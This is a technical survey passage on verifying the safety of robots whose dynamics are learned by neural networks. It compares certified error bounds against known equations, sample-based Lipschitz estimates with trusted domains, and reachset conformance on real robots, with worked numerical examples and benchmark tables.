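Reachability computation has improved a good deal. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes reachability analysis as one of the scalable ways to verify learned policies, and notes that early methods often badly over-approximated reachable sets. Software packages built for ordinary dynamical systems now have extensions for neural networks.

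Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, compute reachable sets fast enough to plan while the robot is moving. They represent each set as a simple polynomial plus an interval that bounds the polynomial's error, and use CROWN for the neural parts. Their program evaluates many candidate plans at once on a graphics processor. The planner scores each candidate by how well it does the task and by the size of its reachable set, carries out the beginning of the best one, and plans again from the new state. The experiments include a quadrotor and a robot that pushes a T-shaped block, with tests on hardware and on systems of up to 72 dimensions, far more than a grid can handle.

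The treatment of modelling error has advanced less. Shen and Chou list sensing errors, modelling errors and external disturbances as reasons why the true state may differ from the estimate, and their problem statement represents all of them by one box around the starting state. That box is the right description of a sensing error, but a modelling error recurs at every step. With $L = 1.1$, a starting box of radius 0.01 grows to at most 1.2 after 50 steps, while an error of 0.01 at every step can add up to 11.6. With $L = 0.9$, the starting box shrinks to 0.00005, while the repeated error can still add up to 0.1. Covering that 0.1 with a starting box would require a radius of about 19. The better the controller is at removing deviations, the worse a starting box represents modelling error. Frequent replanning from a fresh measurement limits the problem, because errors then accumulate only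 over the length of one plan.

Shen and Chou also penalise the size of the reachable sets when they train the dynamics model. The penalty favours a model that brings states closer together, whether or not the real system does. In the growth formula, this lowers the model's $L$ but may raise $\varepsilon$. The error bound can still shrink considerably. For example, going from $L = 1.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$ to $L = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$ reduces the 50-step bound from 11.6 to 0.2. But the new model's small reachable sets prove nothing about the real system until someone has measured the new $\varepsilon$ and added it at each step.

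In discrete time, one can add the error set $W$ to the interval part of the set representation after every step, and the result contains every state the noisy model can reach at that step.

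## Proving the error bound when the true equations are known

Adding $W$ at every step gives a valid reachable set only if $W$ contains the model's errors. A program can prove that it does when the designer already has equations for the system and trains a network to imitate them, as Wu and colleagues did with the bicycle model of their car. The formulas for $f$ and the weights of $g$ are then both known, so the program can try to prove that $f$ and $g$ never differ by more than a given amount.

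People approximate known equations with a ReLU network because nonlinear equations are hard to analyse. In the 2021 round of the annual competition for programs that verify nonlinear systems, the largest model had seven variables. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and engineers have good software for analysing piecewise linear systems.

### Training a network against a solver

Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023), in *Neural Abstractions*, work in continuous time. The equations give the rate of change of the state, $\dot{x} = f(x)$, on a bounded domain $X$. Any controller is already part of $f$. The network $g$ imitates $f$, so the modelling error here is an error in the rate, not in the next state. The aim is a network and a number $\varepsilon$ with

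$$\|f(x) - g(x)\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \in X.$$

The program first samples points from the domain $X$, computes $f$ at each one, and fits the network by gradient descent. The user either fixes $\varepsilon$ in advance or lets the program pick a value somewhat above the largest error on the samples. The program then uses a solver to search $X$ for a state where the error exceeds $\varepsilon$. If the solver finds one, the program adds it and some points sampled nearby to the training data and trains again. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the bound holds throughout $X$, including at points that were never sampled.

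The solver is dReal, which handles formulas with polynomials, sines and exponentials. No algorithm can decide all such formulas, so dReal allows a small tolerance that the user sets. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) uses dReal to bound the error of a network that approximates the Hamilton-Jacobi function $V$. It explains that if dReal reports no violation, the bound is proven, but a point reported as a violation may satisfy the bound and only come within the tolerance of violating it. Such a false alarm is harmless in training because it only adds another round.

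### Why safety carries over

As in discrete time, every run of the original equations is also a run of the noisy network, with the modelling error as $d$:

$$\dot{x} = g(x) + d, \qquad \|d\| \le \varepsilon.$$

Here a solver has proved the containment assumption, so if the noisy network is safe, the original equations are safe too. If the equations include a disturbance of size up to $\delta$, the network has to match $f$ to within $\varepsilon - \delta$, so that the error and the disturbance together stay within $\varepsilon$. A similar reduction works for controllers. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) replaces a predictive controller with a network and treats the network's error, which has a proved bound, as a bounded disturbance on the state.

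The simplest benchmark is a water tank whose level follows $\dot{x} = 1.5 - \sqrt{x}$. The level starts between 0 and 0.01 and must not reach 2 within two units of time. The true level at the end is about 1.3. If $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the noisy network can raise the level faster than the true rate by up to 0.2, because the network may be 0.1 too high and the disturbance can add another 0.1. A fuller tank drains faster, so the excess grows by at most 0.2 per unit of time and is at most 0.4 after two units. The level therefore stays below about 1.71, which is within the safe limit of 2.

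The slope of $\sqrt{x}$ is infinite at zero, so this $f$ has no Lipschitz constant there, and many verification methods fail for that reason. The argument above still works because it only requires $g$ to be close to $f$. Even a straight line can satisfy this, since $2.5x + 0.05$ stays within 0.05 of $\sqrt{x}$ for all $x$ from 0 to 0.16.

### From network to hybrid automaton

To compute the reachable sets, Abate and colleagues turn the noisy network into a *hybrid automaton*, a system that follows one differential equation at a time and switches between them. For a fixed pattern of ReLU units that are on (positive input) or off, the whole network reduces to an affine function $Ax + b$. The states that produce this pattern form a polyhedron, a region with flat sides. Each such region becomes one *mode* of the automaton, with the dynamics

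$$\dot{x} = Ax + b + d, \qquad \|d\| \le \varepsilon,$$

and the system changes mode when it crosses into a neighbouring region.

A network with $H$ hidden units has $2^H$ patterns, but few of them occur. The network for a jet engine model has 26 units and 67 million patterns, of which only 8 correspond to a region in the domain. The program finds these by checking, one unit at a time, whether the unit's dividing plane cuts the current region. If it doesn't, only one of the unit's two settings is possible there, and the program drops the other setting and all patterns that would follow from it. A tool called SpaceEx then computes sets that contain all reachable states of the automaton.

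### Comparison with Flow*

Flow* is an established program that works on the nonlinear equations directly, enclosing the solutions in high-order Taylor polynomials. Abate and colleagues ran both methods on six small models, over horizons of 1 to 2 units of time. Times are in seconds, and the last column shows how much of the network method's time was spent proving the error bound.

| Model (variables) | Flow* | Network method, total | Proving the bound |
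| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jet engine (2) | 1.3 | 215 | 194 |
| Steam governor (3) | 62 | 219 | 177 |
| Exponential (2) | fails after 1,034 | 308 | 278 |
| Water tank (1) | fails | 49 | 0.001 |
| Non-Lipschitz 1 (2) | fails | 19 | 0.5 |
| Non-Lipschitz 2 (2) | fails | 59 | 15 |

Abate and colleagues describe the network method's performance as comparable to that of Flow* on ordinary models. That is generous, because Flow* is 165 times faster on the jet engine and three and a half times faster on the governor. The case for the network method depends on the other four models. Three contain roots whose derivatives are infinite at zero, and Flow* requires derivatives. In the fourth, which contains a sine of an exponential, the enclosures Flow* computes blow up before the end of the time horizon.

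An older way to get a piecewise-affine model with a proved error is to cover the domain with a regular mesh and interpolate between the corners of each cell. For the jet engine, a mesh of 8 cells has an error bound of 1.33, while a network with 9 regions averages 0.11. With 128 cells the mesh bound falls to 0.083, and a network with 61 regions reaches 0.058. The mesh figures come from a general formula based on second derivatives, so the actual mesh errors may be smaller. Training can place the regions where the function bends, which a regular mesh can't do. But a mesh always reaches the desired accuracy if the cells are small enough, while half of the runs with the smallest network for the exponential model failed to prove even a bound of 0.5 within 300 seconds.

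### Certified first-order models

In the three slowest cases, proving the bound took at least 80% of the total time. The solver has to handle a nonlinear function and a network in a single formula. Certified first-order models, a method from 2025, avoid this by first replacing the nonlinear function with a linear one.

The method divides the domain into boxes. On a box with centre $c$, it replaces each component of $f$ by its tangent plane at $c$ plus an interval for whatever the plane leaves out:

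$$f_j(x) = f_j(c) + \nabla f_j(c)\cdot(x-c) + r, \qquad |r| \le \tfrac{1}{2} M_j \|x-c\|^2,$$

where $M_j$ bounds the second derivative of $f_j$ on the box. Let $r_{\max}$ be the upper end of the interval for $r$. To prove that $f_j$ never exceeds $g_j$ by more than $\varepsilon$ on this box, it is enough to show that

$$f_j(c) + \nabla f_j(c)\cdot(x-c) + r_{\max} - g_j(x) \le \varepsilon,$$

and a mirror-image condition covers the other direction. Only a linear function and a ReLU network remain, and an ordinary network verifier can handle those. If the check fails, there are two possibilities. Either the true error exceeds $\varepsilon$ at some point of the box, and the program records that point as a counterexample, or the interval for $r$ was too wide. In the second case the program halves the box along one axis and tries again.

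The jet engine shows how this adapts to the function. Its first equation is

$$\dot{x} = -y - 1.5x^2 - 0.5x^3 - 0.1,$$

with a second derivative in $x$ of $-3-3x$, at most 6 in size on the domain $[-1,1]^2$. A box that extends $h$ to either side of its centre in $x$ therefore has $|r| \le 3h^2$. For the whole domain this gives 3, which is useless for proving an error of 0.039, but for $h = 0.05$ it gives 0.0075. Near $x = -1$ the function hardly bends, so larger boxes are good enough. The second equation, $\dot{y} = 3x - y$, is linear and needs no division at all, because the program handles each component separately.

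The table compares the time in seconds for one check of a finished network. The earlier table counted every round of the training loop. The large networks have three layers of 64 units.

| Model (inputs) | Network | dReal | First-order models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Water tank (1) | 12 units | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Water tank (1) | large | 459 | 0.56 |
| Jet engine (2) | 26 units | 27 | 4.4 |
| Jet engine (2) | large | over 1 hour | 19 |
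| Steam governor (3) | 12 units | 39 | 0.18 |
| Steam governor (3) | large | over 1 hour | 69 |
| Spacecraft (7) | large | over 1 hour | 95 |

The speedup on the large water-tank network is about 820-fold, and processing many boxes in parallel on the eight-core test machine can explain at most a factor of eight. Larger networks also have smaller errors. The proved bound falls from 0.039 to 0.012 for the jet engine and from 0.097 to 0.007 for the water tank. The spacecraft model's seven inputs are five state variables plus the size and angle of the thrust, so the bound holds for any policy that keeps to the allowed thrusts.

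When the bound fails somewhere, dReal returns only one counterexample, whereas the box method also shows where the bound holds. In one test, a network predicted 50 steps of a two-variable system at once, with a mean squared error of 0.002 on validation data. The program proved an error below 0.1 on 99.03% of the domain. Despite the low validation error, it also found violations at two starting points, both near a corner of the domain, where training data are often sparse. The certified boxes can still serve as the region of validity if the safety proof shows that the system stays inside them.

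Proving a bound still takes a long time for very large networks. In the largest test, a network with 67,000 parameters imitated one with 4.2 million that had learned the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos. Proving an error bound of 0.6 took 89 hours and about 3.5 million boxes. Each prediction covers 0.02 time units, so errors of 0.6 per step could add up to 30 within one time unit, half the width of the domain, even if the dynamics didn't amplify them.

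### A small error set or an analysable network

Faster proofs allow larger networks, but the designer still has to compute reachable sets for them. A steam governor network with 10 units has 27 regions on average and an error bound of 0.27. With 20 units, the bound drops to 0.18 and the number of regions rises to 236. Tools for hybrid automata can rarely handle more than about a hundred modes, so a network with 192 units is probably too large for them.

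Edwards, Giacobbe and Abate (2023), in *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction*, compare three kinds of network. In the first, the rate of change is constant within each region. The second is the ReLU network, with affine dynamics in each region. The third uses smooth sigmoid units and has no regions, so it remains a nonlinear equation and goes to Flow*, but without the infinite derivatives of the original. For the second non-Lipschitz model, the averages over ten runs were:

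| Dynamics | Error bound | Modes | Seconds for reachable sets | Seconds in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant in each region | 1.97 | 73 | 16 | 33 |
| Affine in each region | 0.12 | 24 | 4.4 | 86 |
| Smooth | 0.08 | 1 | 266 | 368 |

On this benchmark the constant model, the crudest, takes longer to analyse than the affine model, because its large error set makes the reachable sets spread into many more regions. On the one-variable water tank it is the quickest, at 0.01 seconds against 0.08 for the affine model. On the four-variable benchmark it fails. Its error bounds there, summed over the coordinates, average 2.57, although the rates vary so little that a single constant vector would achieve 2.0. Edwards and colleagues attribute the poor result to the training method. They had to search for the weights without gradients, because a step function has zero gradient almost everywhere.

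The affine networks seem the best compromise. They scaled to a tank model with six variables, although three of those runs hit the half-hour limit. Edwards and colleagues improve them by proving a separate error bound for each region. In a test on the second non-Lipschitz model, this cut the average error from 0.14 to 0.07 and added about two seconds of solver time, and SpaceEx finished six runs out of ten instead of three.

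Bound propagation avoids the limit on modes because it never lists the regions. Shen and Chou's program accepts networks in both continuous and discrete time, so it could take a larger certified network if it added the error set throughout the run. *Closing the Loop* (2026) does without the substitute network and verifies neural controllers on known nonlinear equations by branch and bound, which splits a hard problem into easier parts.

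### The domain and the physical system

The error bound is guaranteed only on the domain $X$, so the reachable sets of the noisy network must stay strictly inside $X$ for the whole horizon. This requirement is easy to overlook. For example, the speed tests for first-order models certify the water tank's network for levels from 0.1 to 10, but in the safety problem the tank starts between 0 and 0.01, so that certificate does not cover the start of the run.

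The proof also assumes that the equations are correct. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, notes that models of physical systems are often only partly known, with hidden variables and imprecise parameters. Suppose the real tank drains 10% more slowly than the formula predicts. The rate is then wrong by up to 0.14 for levels up to 2, which is more than the network's error of 0.1. The designer can allow for this by setting $\delta = 0.14$ and $\varepsilon = 0.24$, but the simple estimate used above then puts the level at up to 1.99, which is barely safe. A solver cannot compute the 0.14 from the equations, because it depends on how the real tank behaves.

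The same problem arises when the "true" function is a learned model. Edwards and colleagues fitted a smooth network to data from a two-variable system and then built an affine abstraction of it. Flow* took 205 seconds to analyse the original network, while building and analysing the abstraction took 18 seconds, with a proved error bound of 0.20. That bound applies only to the difference between the abstraction and the original network. To cover the system that produced the data, the designer must also bound the original network's error and add that bound to the 0.20.

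## Estimating the error bound from samples

When the real system's equations are unknown, a solver cannot compare the model with them. The designer can only run the system from chosen states and measure the difference between where it goes and what the model predicted. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (Knuth, Chou et al., 2020) presents a method for planning robot motions under these conditions. The method uses the errors at a finite number of samples to compute a bound that also covers the points between them, which a box containing the validation errors does not do. The planner then keeps the robot in the region where the bound holds.

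### From sampled errors to the points between them

Suppose someone has run the real system from state $\bar x$ with action $\bar u$, and so knows the modelling error $e(\bar x,\bar u)$. For a new pair $(x,u)$, the triangle inequality gives

$$\|e(x,u)\| \le \|e(\bar x,\bar u)\| + \|e(x,u)-e(\bar x,\bar u)\| \le \|e(\bar x,\bar u)\| + L_e\,\|(x,u)-(\bar x,\bar u)\|.$$

Here $L_e$ is the Lipschitz constant of the error, not of the model or the true system. A fast system can have a small $L_e$ if the model captures most of its motion. The inequality holds for every sample, so the designer can take the smallest of the resulting bounds.

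The scalar system from the first section has the error $e = 0.2x$, so $L_e = 0.2$. Suppose the designer samples it at $x = -1, -0.5, 0, 0.5$ and $1$. At $x = 0.7$, the sample at 1 gives a bound of $0.2 + 0.2\times 0.3 = 0.26$, and the sample at 0.5 gives $0.1 + 0.2\times 0.2 = 0.14$, which equals the true error. But if the designer wrongly believed that $L_e = 0.1$, the sample at 0 would give 0.07, half the true error. Taking the smallest bound makes a constant that is too low more dangerous, because a single sample whose bound is too low makes the final bound too low.

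For a whole region $D$, Knuth and colleagues use a single number,

$$\varepsilon = e_T + L_e\, b_T,$$

where $e_T$ is the largest error at any training point in $D$ and $b_T$, the *dispersion*, is the farthest that any point of $D$ lies from a training point. In the example, $\varepsilon = 0.2 + 0.2\times 0.25 = 0.25$, a little above the true maximum of 0.2. The error set $W$ is then a ball of radius $\varepsilon$.

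### Estimating the Lipschitz constant

The slope between two samples is the difference between their errors divided by the distance between the two points. $L_e$ is the largest slope over all pairs of points in $D$, so the largest slope in a finite sample is generally lower than $L_e$. Knuth and colleagues estimate how much lower using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima.

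Their program draws a batch of random pairs, keeps the largest slope, and repeats this for many batches. According to the Fisher-Tippett-Gnedenko theorem, if the distribution of such maxima settles down as the batches grow, it approaches one of three types. Only one of them, the reverse Weibull, has a finite upper limit $\gamma$:

$$P(s \le w) = \exp\!\left(-\Big(\frac{\gamma-w}{\alpha}\Big)^{\beta}\right) \quad \text{for } w<\gamma .$$

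The program fits $\gamma$, the scale $\alpha$ and the shape $\beta$ to the batch maxima, checks the fit with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, and takes the fitted $\gamma$ as its estimate of $L_e$. It then adds a margin, which is 1.96 standard errors of the fit for a confidence of $\rho = 0.975$. In one of the robot-arm experiments, the fitted $\gamma$ was 0.087 and the margin was 0.001.

The method needs two more constants, which describe how fast the learned model changes with the state. If each of the three estimates uses independent samples, all three are high enough with probability $\rho^3$, or about 92.7%.

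This figure is less certain than it looks. The theorem concerns batches of infinite size, as Knuth and colleagues acknowledge, and the goodness-of-fit test can reject a Weibull distribution but can't establish one. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) states that nobody can estimate an upper bound on a Lipschitz constant without sampling every input, since the slope may be steeper at an unsampled one. The arm experiment above used 275 samples for the estimate. If the error had a steep patch covering a thousandth of the region, there would be about a 76% chance that all 275 samples missed it.

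CLEVER, a score for how well image classifiers resist adversarial inputs, fits the same kind of distribution to sampled gradients. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) shows that the score can overstate this resistance when the gradients at the sampled points don't reflect how sensitive the model is. The 92.7% similarly depends on assuming that the samples represent the steepest parts of the error.

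### Why the confidence does not decay with time

Sampling is the only random step in the procedure. If the estimate is at least as large as the true constant, the bound $\|e\|\le\varepsilon$ holds throughout the region. Because the error function and the region are fixed, the bound then holds at every step of every plan that stays in the region, however long the robot runs.

A guarantee for each trajectory is weaker than one for all trajectories together. If each run is safe with probability 99% and the runs are independent, the probability that 100 runs are all safe is only about 37%. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros, 2026) gives another kind of guarantee, whose probability is an average over randomly drawn planning problems.

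With Knuth and colleagues' method, the designer takes the 7.3% risk once, when estimating the constant. But if the estimate is too low, every later plan relies on the same false bound, and running the robot again does not correct it. As with any error set estimated from data, the bound also holds only if the system does not drift after the sampling.

### The trusted domain

Knuth and colleagues call the region of validity $D$ the *trusted domain*. They discard training points with unusually large errors and define $D$ as the union of balls of radius $r$, in the joint space of states and actions, around the remaining points.

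A plan has to keep some distance from the edge of $D$, because the real robot can be up to $\varepsilon$ away from it. Checking this is simple if $L_e < 1$ and

$$r > \frac{e_T}{1-L_e}.$$

Every point of $D$ is within $r$ of a training point, so $\varepsilon \le e_T + L_e r$, and the condition makes this bound smaller than $r$. If a planned pair is within $r-\varepsilon$ of at least one training point, the whole $\varepsilon$-ball around the pair is then inside $D$.

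For instance, if $e_T = 0.1$ and $L_e = 0.2$, $r$ has to exceed 0.125. With $r = 0.15$, the error bound is at most 0.13 and the plan has to stay within 0.02 of training points, which is hardly practical. With $r = 0.5$, the bound rises to 0.2, but the plan can be up to 0.3 from training points. A larger domain therefore makes planning easier as long as $L_e$ stays the same, but the error may well be steeper farther from the data. The program starts with a small $r$, estimates $L_e$ again each time it increases $r$, and fails if $L_e$ reaches 1.

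### Returning to the plan in one step

Staying within $\varepsilon$ of the plan at every step requires feedback, since one-step errors otherwise accumulate. Knuth and colleagues restrict the learned model to the form

$$g(x,u) = g_0(x) + g_1(x)\,u,$$

which is linear in the action once the state is fixed. The true system need not have this form. Suppose the plan puts the robot at $x_k$ and it has actually arrived at $\tilde x_k$, at most $\varepsilon$ away. The controller looks for an action $\tilde u_k$ with

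$$g_0(\tilde x_k) + g_1(\tilde x_k)\,\tilde u_k = x_{k+1}.$$

According to the model, this action leads exactly to the next planned state. The real robot misses that state by at most $\varepsilon$, and the same reasoning applies at each later step. In the growth formula $d_{t+1}\le\varepsilon+L\,d_t$, the feedback has made $L$ zero, so errors from earlier steps do not carry over.

The planner has to know in advance that a suitable action exists for every state the robot might be in. Let $L_0$ and $L_1$ be the Lipschitz constants of $g_0$ and $g_1$, and let $p$ be the norm of the pseudo-inverse of $g_1(x_k)$, which is large when some direction is hard to control. If $p L_1\varepsilon < 1$, the action exists and differs from the planned one by at most

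$$\frac{p\,(L_1\varepsilon\,\|u_k\| + L_0\varepsilon)}{1-p L_1\varepsilon}.$$

The plan has to leave enough of the control range unused to allow for the largest correction. In the scalar model $x' = x+u$, $p = 1$, $L_0 = 1$ and $L_1 = 0$, so for $\varepsilon = 0.25$ the correction is at most 0.25. If the motor allows $|u|\le 1$, the plan can use actions with $|u|\le 0.75$.

The proof has a small gap here. The error bound has to hold at the pair $(\tilde x_k,\tilde u_k)$ that the robot uses, but the planner leaves a margin of $\varepsilon$ around the planned pair, and the state deviation alone can be that large. In the scalar example, deviations of 0.25 in state and 0.25 in action put the actual pair 0.35 from the planned one. The follow-up *Model Error Propagation* closes the gap by making the margin large enough for both deviations.

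The planner is a variant of the rapidly exploring random tree, which grows a tree of reachable states from the start. At each extension, it tries several random actions and predicts their results with the learned model. It discards an action unless the state-action pair is close enough to a training point, the one-step correction exists, and the $\varepsilon$-ball around the predicted state is free of obstacles. It then keeps the remaining action whose predicted state is closest to the goal. If a correction can also map the last planned state to itself, the robot stays near the goal indefinitely.

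### Tracking errors and collisions

Knuth and colleagues compare the method with a naive planner on three simulated systems. The naive planner uses a learned model but ignores the trusted domain and the feedback condition. For each run, they measure the largest distance between the plan and the real trajectory. The table gives the average over runs, with the worst run in brackets. Both planners' trajectories use feedback.

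| System | Runs | Bound $\varepsilon$ | Trusted-domain planner | Naive planner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-variable test system | 70 | 0.215 | 0.099 (0.199) | 8.7 (15.2) |
| Quadrotor, 6 states | 100 | 0.134 | 0.003 (0.008) | 10.6 (153) |
| Robot arm, 7 joints | 25 | 0.111 | 0.010 (0.038) | 0.090 (1.27) |

The paper's text gives the quadrotor's worst error as 0.011, which is still far below the bound. The naive planner even had an advantage, because it could use the better of two models, one of which was trained on more data.

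Feedback matters as much as the domain. Without feedback, the first system's trajectories ended up an average of 12.8 away from trusted-domain plans. But with naive quadrotor plans, feedback raised the average error from 4.3 to 10.6, because the controller computed its corrections from a model that was wrong where the drone was flying.

In tests with obstacles, the quadrotor completed 500 trusted-domain plans without a collision, and the arm, which had to move from below a table to above it, completed 20. The naive planner collided in the examples shown for both robots, but the paper reports no collision rate for it. Zero collisions in 20 runs is weak evidence by itself, since a true collision rate of 14% would produce that result one time in twenty. The arm's largest deviation was 0.107, close to the bound of 0.111. The program checked the arm for collisions by sampling random joint positions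 inside the $\varepsilon$-ball, so it could miss a collision.

### When repeated trials differ

A worst-case proof can cover bounded randomness with a larger $W$, but randomness makes $W$ harder to estimate from slopes. In a deterministic system, a given point always leads to the same next state, so the difference between the errors at two nearby points shows how fast the error varies. If repeated trials at a point give different results, the recorded error is only one of several possible errors, and the slope reflects noise as well as the change in error between points.

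Suppose that noise of up to 0.01 affects each outcome in the scalar example. The outcomes of two samples 0.001 apart can differ by about 0.02 from noise alone, which gives an estimated slope of 20 when the true constant is 0.2. With $b_T = 0.25$, this alone puts $\varepsilon$ above 5. If two trials start from the same state, the slope calculation divides by zero.

If the designer knows a bound on the noise, the slope is easy to correct. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) subtracts twice the noise bound from each difference before dividing. In the example, this brings the slope back to 0.2 or less. But the corrected slope can never exceed the true constant, so it tends to be too low, which is unsafe, until there is a lot of data.

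Knuth and colleagues suggest estimating the Lipschitz constant of the mean dynamics and modelling the noise separately. This seems reasonable, but the designer can't observe the mean in any single trial and would still have to add a bound on the noise to $\varepsilon$.

In a follow-up paper, *Statistical Safety and Robustness Guarantees for Feedback Motion Planning* (2022), Knuth, Chou and colleagues first applied the slope method to three noisy systems. Each time the fitted distribution had no upper limit, which made the method's failure easy to detect. They then trained a second network $w(x,u)$ to predict the largest error at each point, including noise, and used extreme value theory to estimate how far the real error can exceed $w$. This excess has a finite limit as long as the noise is bounded, even if nearby trials give different errors. The guarantee depends on five estimates, each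 with 99% confidence, which gives about 95% confidence overall.

In the 2022 experiments on physical robots, a small CrazyFlie quadrotor flew 20 plans three times each and never left its computed tube. With naive plans, it went more than 0.2 off course in every run, and a safety stop ended the flight. A wheeled Jackal robot had no collisions in 24 runs. When the planner checked only the planned path and not the tube around it, the robot hit a barrel in 40% of runs. *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* (2026) uses sample trajectories to plan for linear systems with random disturbances of unknown distribution, and aims for safety with a chosen probability.

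### Fewer controls than states

The one-step law requires solving one equation per state coordinate, with one unknown per control, so it generally needs at least as many controls as state coordinates. A robot arm with a velocity command for every joint meets this condition. A car whose state includes position, heading and speed does not, because it has only two controls. The quadrotor in the 2020 experiments meets it only because the simulation lets the controller set all six linear and angular velocities directly, whereas a real quadrotor is controlled through four rotors.

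*Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* removes this requirement. Its controller brings the robot back towards the plan gradually, at an exponential rate $\lambda$, when one measures distance with a suitable learned metric. Because the model's error can grow with the distance from the plan, the effective rate is only

$$\lambda - L_e\sqrt{\bar\lambda/\underline\lambda}\,(1+\delta_u),$$

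where $\bar\lambda$ and $\underline\lambda$ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the metric, and $\delta_u$ measures how strongly the controller reacts. For a quadrotor with six states and two controls, the reported constants give $0.09 - 0.15 = -0.06$. With a negative rate, the guaranteed tube keeps widening, so only fairly short plans can have a useful guarantee. The one-step law has no such limit.

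The experiments also separate the effect of the error bound from the effect of the trusted domain, which the comparison with the naive planner could not do. The table gives the number of runs in which the robot left its computed tube.

| Assumed error and planning region | Car, 50 runs | Quadrotor, 65 runs | 22-state rope, 10 runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lipschitz bound, inside $D$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
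| Average training error, inside $D$ | 6 | 14 | 10 |
| Largest training error, inside $D$ | 0 of 31 | no plan found | 6 |
| Largest training error, anywhere | 48 | 32 | 10 |
| Lipschitz bound, anywhere | 43 | 65 | 9 |

The method in the last row uses the same error formula as the one in the first row, but it fails almost every time because the constant was estimated inside $D$ and is too low elsewhere. The rope results show that the largest training error can be too small to be safe, and the car and quadrotor results show that it can also be too large to plan with.

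### The cost of dense sampling

A small $\varepsilon$ needs a small dispersion, and halving the dispersion in $d$ dimensions takes about $2^d$ times as many points. The 2020 quadrotor has six states and six controls, so the factor is 4,096. Its nine million training points correspond to a grid with fewer than four points along each axis. The arm has 14 dimensions, but 2,475 points were enough because they lay around an expert's trajectories. Its trusted domain was therefore only a thin region around those trajectories.

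Estimating the Lipschitz constant also takes many samples. In the worst case, where the steepest slope occurs at a single point, *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) gives an upper bound of $3\exp(-n\kappa\delta^{2d-1})$ on the probability that an estimate from $n$ random samples is off by more than $\delta$, where $\kappa$ depends on $d$. Halving $\delta$ while keeping this bound the same multiplies $n$ by $2^{2d-1}$, which is about 134 million for the arm.

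Later methods avoid some of this difficulty by making stronger assumptions or giving weaker guarantees. *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems within Prescribed Safe Sets* (2026) gets the constant from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also gives the uncertainty in its slopes, but the designer has to choose in advance how smooth the unknown function is. *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou, 2026) lets the robot leave the data region temporarily, with a conformal bound that covers a limited number of steps. Other methods, such as the one in *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025), simply assume the constant.

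*Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) compares grid sampling, which gives a deterministic guarantee if the Lipschitz constant is correct, with random sampling, which gives a guarantee that holds with a stated confidence level. Both require starting the system repeatedly from specified states. A simulator can do this in microseconds, but it is hard to place a real drone in mid-air at a chosen tilt and speed a million times.

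## Fitting the error set to measurements of real robots

Measuring a modelling error directly requires knowing the state before and after a step, which is rarely possible on a real robot. The encoders in a robot arm measure joint angles but not joint speeds, their readings are noisy, and the robot only visits the states along the trajectories it runs. *Reachset conformance* avoids the need to know the states by comparing the model with the robot's recorded outputs over whole stretches of motion. A model with an error set passes if every recorded measurement lies in the reachable set computed for that test.

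### The definition

Lützow and Althoff (2024), in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, define a test case as a starting state together with a sequence of inputs. For test case $m$, let $Y_k^{(m)}(\text{real})$ be the set of all outputs that the real system could produce at step $k$. Let $Y_k^{(m)}(\text{model})$ be the set of all outputs that the model can produce at that step, over all errors in its error set. The model is reachset conformant if

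$$Y_k^{(m)}(\text{real}) \subseteq Y_k^{(m)}(\text{model}) \quad \text{for every } m \text{ and } k.$$

Nobody can compute the left-hand set for a real robot, so the engineer repeats each test a finite number of times and checks that every recorded output $y_k^{(m,s)}$, where $s$ is the repetition number, lies in $Y_k^{(m)}(\text{model})$.

If a model is conformant and can't produce an output in a forbidden region, neither can the robot. But conformance is weaker than the containment assumption, which requires every real run to be a run of the noisy model. Suppose a model keeps its output constant at some unknown value between $-1$ and 1, while the real output jumps back and forth between $-1$ and 1. Every measurement lies in the model's reachable set, so the model is conformant. This guarantees that the real output never exceeds 1, as in the model, but not that it stays constant.

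A reachable set computed for a safety proof may be too large but not too small. The opposite holds for a conformance test, because a set that is too large can accept a measurement that the model could never produce. Lützow and Althoff therefore require the later safety proof to use the same reachability algorithm or a looser one.

### Finding the smallest conformant error set

Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021), in *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems*, fit error sets to linear models of the form

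$$x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k + Ew_k, \qquad y_k = Cx_k + Du_k + Fv_k.$$

The process error $w_k \in W$ changes the state and so affects all later steps, while the measurement error $v_k \in V$ affects a single reading. The matrices $E$ and $F$ determine where the errors can enter.

Both sets are *zonotopes*. A zonotope consists of all points

$$c + \lambda_1 g_1 + \dots + \lambda_n g_n, \qquad -1 \le \lambda_i \le 1,$$

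where $c$ is its centre and the vectors $g_i$ are its generators. In the plane, one generator gives a line segment, two give a parallelogram and three give a hexagon, as long as no two are parallel. A box is a zonotope with generators along the axes. To multiply a zonotope by a matrix, one multiplies its centre and generators, and to add two zonotopes, one adds their centres and pools their generators. The reachable set of a linear model is therefore also a zonotope, which a program can compute exactly.

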